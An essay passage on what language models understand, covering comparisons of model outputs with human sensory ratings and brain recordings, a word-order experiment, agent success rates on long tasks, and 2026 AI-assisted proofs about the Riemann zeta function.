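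Comparing the arrangement of the words gave a slightly different result. For Google's models, the match with people was about 0.24 lower for both the senses and movement than for the first group of ratings. For OpenAI's models, it was 0.21 lower for movement but only 0.02 lower for the senses. The main finding, that models recover everything except what depends on the body, therefore holds much better for movement than for the senses. Xu and colleagues suggest that people describe movements less often, or that movement concepts depend more on having a body.

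GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was largest for the ratings most closely related to vision. The strength of that relation explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 per cent from PaLM to Gemini. Training on images may have helped, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and something else must have helped too, because GPT-4's agreement with individual people about taste also rose from far below the human level to almost exactly that level, although taste ratings have practically no correlation with visual ones.

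The models were asked to report on people. The prompt for excitement, for instance, asked how arousing "human beings think each word is". The answers therefore show how accurately a model describes people, and an accurate answer doesn't suggest that the model has felt anything. All four models are several generations old. A follow-up, *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026), restates the gap and adds that models match people well on how familiar a word is and how early in life people learn it.

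### Colours without sight

Text turns out to contain a good deal of information about colour. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared models' vectors for colour words with a standard colour space, where distances roughly follow how different two colours look to people. The models had learned only from text, but their arrangement of the words corresponded significantly to the arrangement of the colours. The fit was better for warm colours than for cool ones, and it depended partly on which phrases the words appear in.

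Raja Marjieh and colleagues later asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of colours are. The judgements reproduced the colour wheel, on which violet lies near red although the two are at opposite ends of the rainbow. But the researchers identified each colour by a web design code made up of its amounts of red, green and blue. A model could reconstruct part of the wheel by comparing those amounts, so the study that used ordinary words is better evidence about language. The group also found that training GPT-4 on images didn't reliably improve its visual judgements, which is another reason to be cautious about the 70 per cent.

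These studies are compatible with the poorer results for the senses because they test different things. Placing orange between red and yellow is a different task from estimating how much people rely on smell when they think of a flower. People also learn about colour from language. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people with little or no sight from birth represent colours much as sighted people do. Someone who has never seen orange can understand the sentence "The carrots were orange" in the functional and representational senses without knowing what orange looks like. A language model that arranges colours correctly is, at best, in the same position.

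### Predicting what a brain will do

Most comparisons with brains use a different method, called an encoding model. Researchers record people's brain activity as they listen to or read a text, and give the same text to a language model. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the activity from the model's vectors, and test it on text left out of the fitting. An encoding model is much like a linear probe, except that it predicts a brain response instead of a label.

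A well-known 2021 study found that transformers predicted nearly all the brain activity that could in principle be predicted from the sentences. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports that a 2024 reanalysis attributed much of this result to how the researchers had divided their data into training and test sets. Each brain measurement resembles the one just before it, so if neighbouring measurements are split between the two sets, a formula can predict the test data well without capturing anything about language.

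A stronger study, *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025), tested whether predictions carry over to new languages. It used 20 multilingual models and recordings of brain activity from people listening to a passage in one of 12 languages. The researchers fitted formulas to the recordings for 11 languages and predicted the responses of speakers of the twelfth, repeating this for each language. The predictions were better than chance even when the languages came from different families. Formulas fitted to earlier recordings, some from people who had read English sentences, also predicted the brain activity of people listening to nine further languages.

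A formula that relied on English spelling or word order would be of little use for Korean. Word length and word frequency didn't account for the results, and the researchers found no sign that similar grammar or similar sounds did. They conclude that the brains and the models share something about meaning. Models that place a sentence and its translation close together gave the best predictions, which fits that conclusion.

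The study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in November 2026 as *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*. In the preprint, the average correlation between predicted and actual brain activity was about 0.23 within a language and 0.22 for a new one, with two or three people per language. Both correlations are modest, and brain scans are noisy. The small difference between them is more impressive, because almost everything the formulas had captured carried over to the new language. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, found a similar transfer among English, Chinese and French speakers who heard the same story.

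### Who bit whom

In a natural story, sentences with different meanings usually also contain different words. A model could therefore predict brain activity fairly well from the words alone, without representing how they combine. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ only in who bit whom, and averaging the words' vectors gives both sentences the same vector.

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025), in *When word order matters*, designed an experiment around this difference. They wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18, with most words shared within each set. One set includes "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and a version in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment. Thirty people, not counting nine who were excluded, read every sentence four times in a powerful brain scanner. The sentences form 5,778 pairs, and the main test used the 918 pairs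 in which both sentences came from the same set.

The researchers compared the brain's pattern of similarities with those of four methods. The first averages word vectors and ignores their order. The second uses the vectors that five transformers give to whole sentences. The third draws each sentence as a graph of concepts linked by roles and counts the links that two graphs share. The fourth sorts the words by role and compares verb with verb, agent with agent and so on. The verb has a weight of 3 and each main participant a weight of 2, and each match is worth 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the words. If "dog" and "man" had a similarity of 0.2, the two biting sentences would score

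$$\frac{3(0.5+1)+2(0.5+0.2)+2(0.5+0.2)}{3(0.5+1)+2(0.5+1)+2(0.5+1)}=\frac{7.3}{10.5}\approx 0.70$$

of what two identical sentences score.

A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs. The brain figures are for the language areas.

| Method | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
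| Averaged word vectors | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers' sentence vectors | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Graphs of concepts | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Words sorted by role | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4, asked for ratings | – | 0.84 |
| People's ratings | about 0 | – |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. They matched brain activity better than averaged words did, but clearly worse than the two methods with explicit roles. Over all 5,778 pairs, where most sentences differ in vocabulary, every method correlated positively and the differences between methods were mostly small. This supports the suspicion that earlier studies had largely measured sensitivity to words. Fodor and colleagues cite other studies that point the same way. In some, shuffling a sentence's words lowered the match only modestly, and in some, even untrained transformers matched brain activity well.

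The best correlation with the brain is only 0.07, and part of it may be unrelated to meaning. A reviewer whose comments eLife published with *When word order matters* points out that the methods with explicit roles correlated most clearly with the visual cortex, and that their correlation with other regions shrank after the researchers controlled for visual cortex activity. Sentences with similar roles may look alike on a screen. The four methods ranked in the same order with or without this control.

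The last two rows of the table make it very hard to read the result as a failure of understanding. People's judgements of what the sentences mean had almost no correlation with people's brain activity, and nobody would conclude that the raters didn't understand English. Fodor and colleagues suspect that comparing many similar pairs affected the ratings. GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's better than any other method's did. GPT-4 also sorted the words into roles for the method that matched the brain best, so a transformer had worked out who brought what to whom.

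Fodor and colleagues say their results don't show that transformers lack information about roles. They tested a single vector for each sentence, whereas a transformer answering a question can represent the agent at one token position and the recipient at another. Their results are evidence that transformers don't combine words and roles into one summary the way the brain seems to, at least for the short, artificial sentences they tested.

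### Same pattern, different mechanism

Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues that a close match can help to narrow down theories of how the brain handles language but can't by itself identify the mechanism. Someone could predict a quartz watch's readings almost perfectly from a pendulum clock's, even though the clock keeps time with a swinging weight and the watch with a vibrating crystal. Murphy is replying to Nastase and colleagues, who suggest that language models might provide a "fully mechanistic model" of language.

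Keller and Eisenmann summarise the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for describing a system, which are the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Similar patterns in two systems are good evidence that both keep track of similar things, which belongs mostly to the first level, but they are weaker evidence about the procedure. Steigman (2025), in *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*, describes recordings from the Hebrew University in which later brain responses to a story matched deeper layers of language models. This is some evidence about the procedure, because it suggests that both build up meaning in stages. But any system that takes in more context as it goes along might show the same order, including one that follows explicit grammatical rules.

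A match with human judgements or brain activity has the same main weakness as a probe, because it doesn't show that the model uses the information. De Varda's results make it more likely that multilingual models have states organised by meaning, which counts in favour of representational understanding. But only an intervention could show that those states control what a model writes.

What a mismatch shows depends on what the researchers compared. A model whose activations are arranged differently from a brain's may solve the same problem in another way. Keller and Eisenmann mention a similar argument about tracking other people's beliefs, which is that we should expect a system with different experience to show this ability differently. The poor ratings for movement are stronger evidence against understanding, because a model that misjudges how far people use their hands or torsos in dealing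 with something has got a fact about people wrong, whatever its internal procedure. Even so, the gap is narrow, since someone who has never been able to smell may give poor answers about the scent of roses and still know what a rose is.

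## What new proofs and real work show

Chollet's 2017 essay on The Keras Blog also listed professional work that he considered out of reach for deep learning models, "no matter how much data you throw ...". One example was writing a codebase from a product manager's description of the software. Chollet thought that even millions of such descriptions, each paired with the finished code, could not train a model to do this. He argued that this task, applying the scientific method and long-term planning all require more than a chain of continuous mappings can do.

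### Three forecasts

The forecast about programming has proved the least accurate. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR timed skilled people on software tasks and estimated how long a task could be before models failed half the time. That length was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the length models could handle had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company's agents could, under human direction, carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These figures don't cover building a whole commercial product from one description. But Chollet's reason for the forecast also applied to small programs, such as his example of sorting, so success on programs much smaller than a commercial codebase is enough to refute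 it.

Research involves having an idea, testing it and judging the result, and models are best at the testing. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI's agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed infrastructure and monitored experiments, and did little high-level planning. In interviews described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

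For planning, the best figures come from OpenAI's November report on the same subject. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of delegated tasks that agents completed without any human intervention:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

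If agents failed only through slips at a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, as with the Tower of Hanoi. The success rate on the longer tasks would be about 21 per cent in October and about 5 per cent in March, but the real figures are clearly higher. Agents may notice and repair some of their mistakes, or researchers may hand over only the long tasks that look easy. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the improvement since March could come from people choosing tasks better.

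Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Chollet's forecast about planning was therefore wrong as an absolute claim, though someone who gave an agent a day's work in October would still usually have had to step in.

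### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics gives a cleaner test than office work because a proof is either valid or not, and because everyone can tell when a famous problem was still open. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the function

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\frac{1}{4^s}+\dots$$

The sum converges only when the real part of $s$ is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these other zeros determine how much the number of primes below $x$ can differ from a simple estimate.

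In October 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that this limits the error in the estimate of the number of primes below $x$ to roughly $x^{7/8}$. There are about $1.8\times10^{22}$ primes below $10^{24}$, so the error there is at most around $10^{21}$. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce this to around $10^{12}$, ignoring some slowly growing factors.

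Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge on how the work was divided. Alpöge was trying to combine two very different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards a real situation that resembled that setting. From there, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

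One of Claude's suggestions illustrates this. Sergei Stepanov's proof of a similar hypothesis, for number systems built from polynomials, relies on a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Mathematicians can check this by differentiating the function. Nobody can differentiate whole numbers, so the proof had no obvious counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge and Claude considered a chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would imitate some of the repeated vanishing. Claude proposed that for a sum over the primes up to $X$, the chain should have $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand links for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

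Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. It filled 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, too much for anyone to read in a day. The communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it one day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to check both that the proof was valid and that it proved the right statement. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

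Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that further checks found the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. Rubinstein also describes a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, that Luke Sernau, other Anthropic staff and Claude posted on 25 November. It passed the same kinds of check.

### Whether the proofs could be recall

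A model can't have looked up a proof that nobody had found. Even Block's lookup-table machine could print a proof only if its programmers had recognised it as sound and stored it. Asking a model to prove something unproved guards against memorisation better than changing the names in a school maths problem, because there is no existing answer to leak.

There were many other successes, which makes it less likely that this one was a fluke. djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. But AI might mainly find counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a general claim, so a machine might find one by trying a vast number of candidates.

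But Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples (21 per cent) among the 372 results in OpenAI's release of 6 October, which included the 7/8 result. The model made no reportable progress on about nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems it attempted. It also made mistakes, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

Recalling methods differs from recalling answers. Chollet describes a model as a database that can also produce what lies between its entries. Such a model could combine old techniques in new ways, and some of the new proofs seem to do that. The 7/8 paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not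 be farther apart". The trick is to replace one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative" and repeats the old saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks that they keep reusing.

If applying a known trick to a distant problem counts as interpolation, then much good human mathematics is interpolation too. Chollet could accept this and still describe models as interpolating, but that description would no longer imply a limit on what they can do. The 2017 argument depended on that limit to distinguish models from people.

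### What a checker certifies

A sceptic can rightly reply that Lean certifies the proof, not whoever produced it. Lean would accept the same 17 million lines from a random typist. But a random typist would never produce them, so we still need to explain how Claude did, and the checker explains only how wrong attempts were rejected.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that if the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 papers, they could use them to do all sorts of new things. He is writing about people, but his remark suggests a useful standard for models, close to functional understanding, which is whether they can do more with an idea than complete the proof it came from. There is some evidence that they can. Alpöge reports that the method extended easily to the generalized hypothesis, which covers a whole family of functions like $\zeta$.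 Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the 7/8 result. Claude also helped to cut the Riemann proof to less than half a per cent of its original length, although the first version may have contained a lot of repetition that one could remove without understanding the argument.

Explaining the proof to people has gone more slowly. Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write a guide in the style of traditional number theory. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long, reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses, and proves none of them outright. It came two days after the announcement, which is very early to hold this against anyone. Still, an examiner would doubt that a student understood a proof if the student could produce it but not explain it in a way an expert could follow. A good short explanation would be better evidence of understanding than the certificate.

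The proofs provide little evidence about reference, because a model can do number theory without any contact with coconuts or dogs. Mathematics is therefore a good place to look for functional and representational understanding, but not for the other two kinds.

### How much people contributed

People guided much of this work. Alpöge chose the problem, brought an idea that was already new, and found the setting where it could work. People were also working on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, when the September solution came. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that, hours before OpenAI announced the solution, Tristan Buckmaster posted about progress he and Alpöge had made by building on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

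The reply works less well for OpenAI's 372 results. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. The 7/8 result was an exception to the standard procedure. People still picked the problems and had written the literature that the model drew on, but choosing a question doesn't answer it, and a doctoral student can understand a thesis whose topic was suggested by a supervisor.

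Guidance matters more for the claim that models can do research on their own. They seem weaker at deciding what is worth doing than at doing it, though the two abilities are not clearly separate. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude, asked to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, failed but found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

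### More than a single mapping

Chollet has a better defence than either of these. His 2017 essay was about a network that learns one mapping from inputs to outputs, using a dense sample of correct pairs. It ended by recommending a move towards reasoning and computer programs. Systems that write out their working, run code and check proofs have made something like that move. Developers also train them on whether their attempts succeed, so not every problem needs a worked answer to copy.

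The size of the Riemann proof shows how much the surrounding system contributes. If each file had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all 175,187 files in the library were correct would be about one in 40 million. Almost certainly, then, Claude made errors that were found and fixed along the way. A defender of Chollet can fairly say that these results don't show what a single chain of geometric transformations can do.

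But the non-geometric parts of such a system don't seem to supply the ideas, as Andrew Lampinen argues in *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, a 2026 essay on the blog Infinite Faculty. Lampinen thinks manipulating symbols by strict rules doesn't come naturally to people either. They learn it with effort, rely on paper, and gradually internalise an imperfect version. In one of Lampinen's experiments, people worked through examples of cyclic groups, the structure behind adding hours on a clock, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians make mistakes too, and the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can undo a transformation built from polynomials, became notorious for its failed proofs. A language model found a counterexample to it in 2026. Terence Tao judged that a brute-force search would have been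 very unlikely to find it.

Lampinen concludes that for both people and networks, formal symbols are tools outside the system that has the ideas. His main evidence comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind's system reached silver-medal standard by reasoning in the formal language Lean. A language model guided its search, and people translated the problems. A year later, a system that reasoned entirely in ordinary language reached gold. The comparison is suggestive but not decisive. Models improved in many other ways that year, and the Riemann proof shows that a strict checker becomes much more valuable once an argument is too long for anyone to read.

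Even so, it is hard to see how the checker could have proposed a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ theta lifts. That suggestion came from a network whose every step is the kind of operation Chollet described, repeated in a loop with its own notes as input. The network might never have found it in a single pass, but a mathematician would also prove little after one glance at a problem, without paper or time to reconsider.
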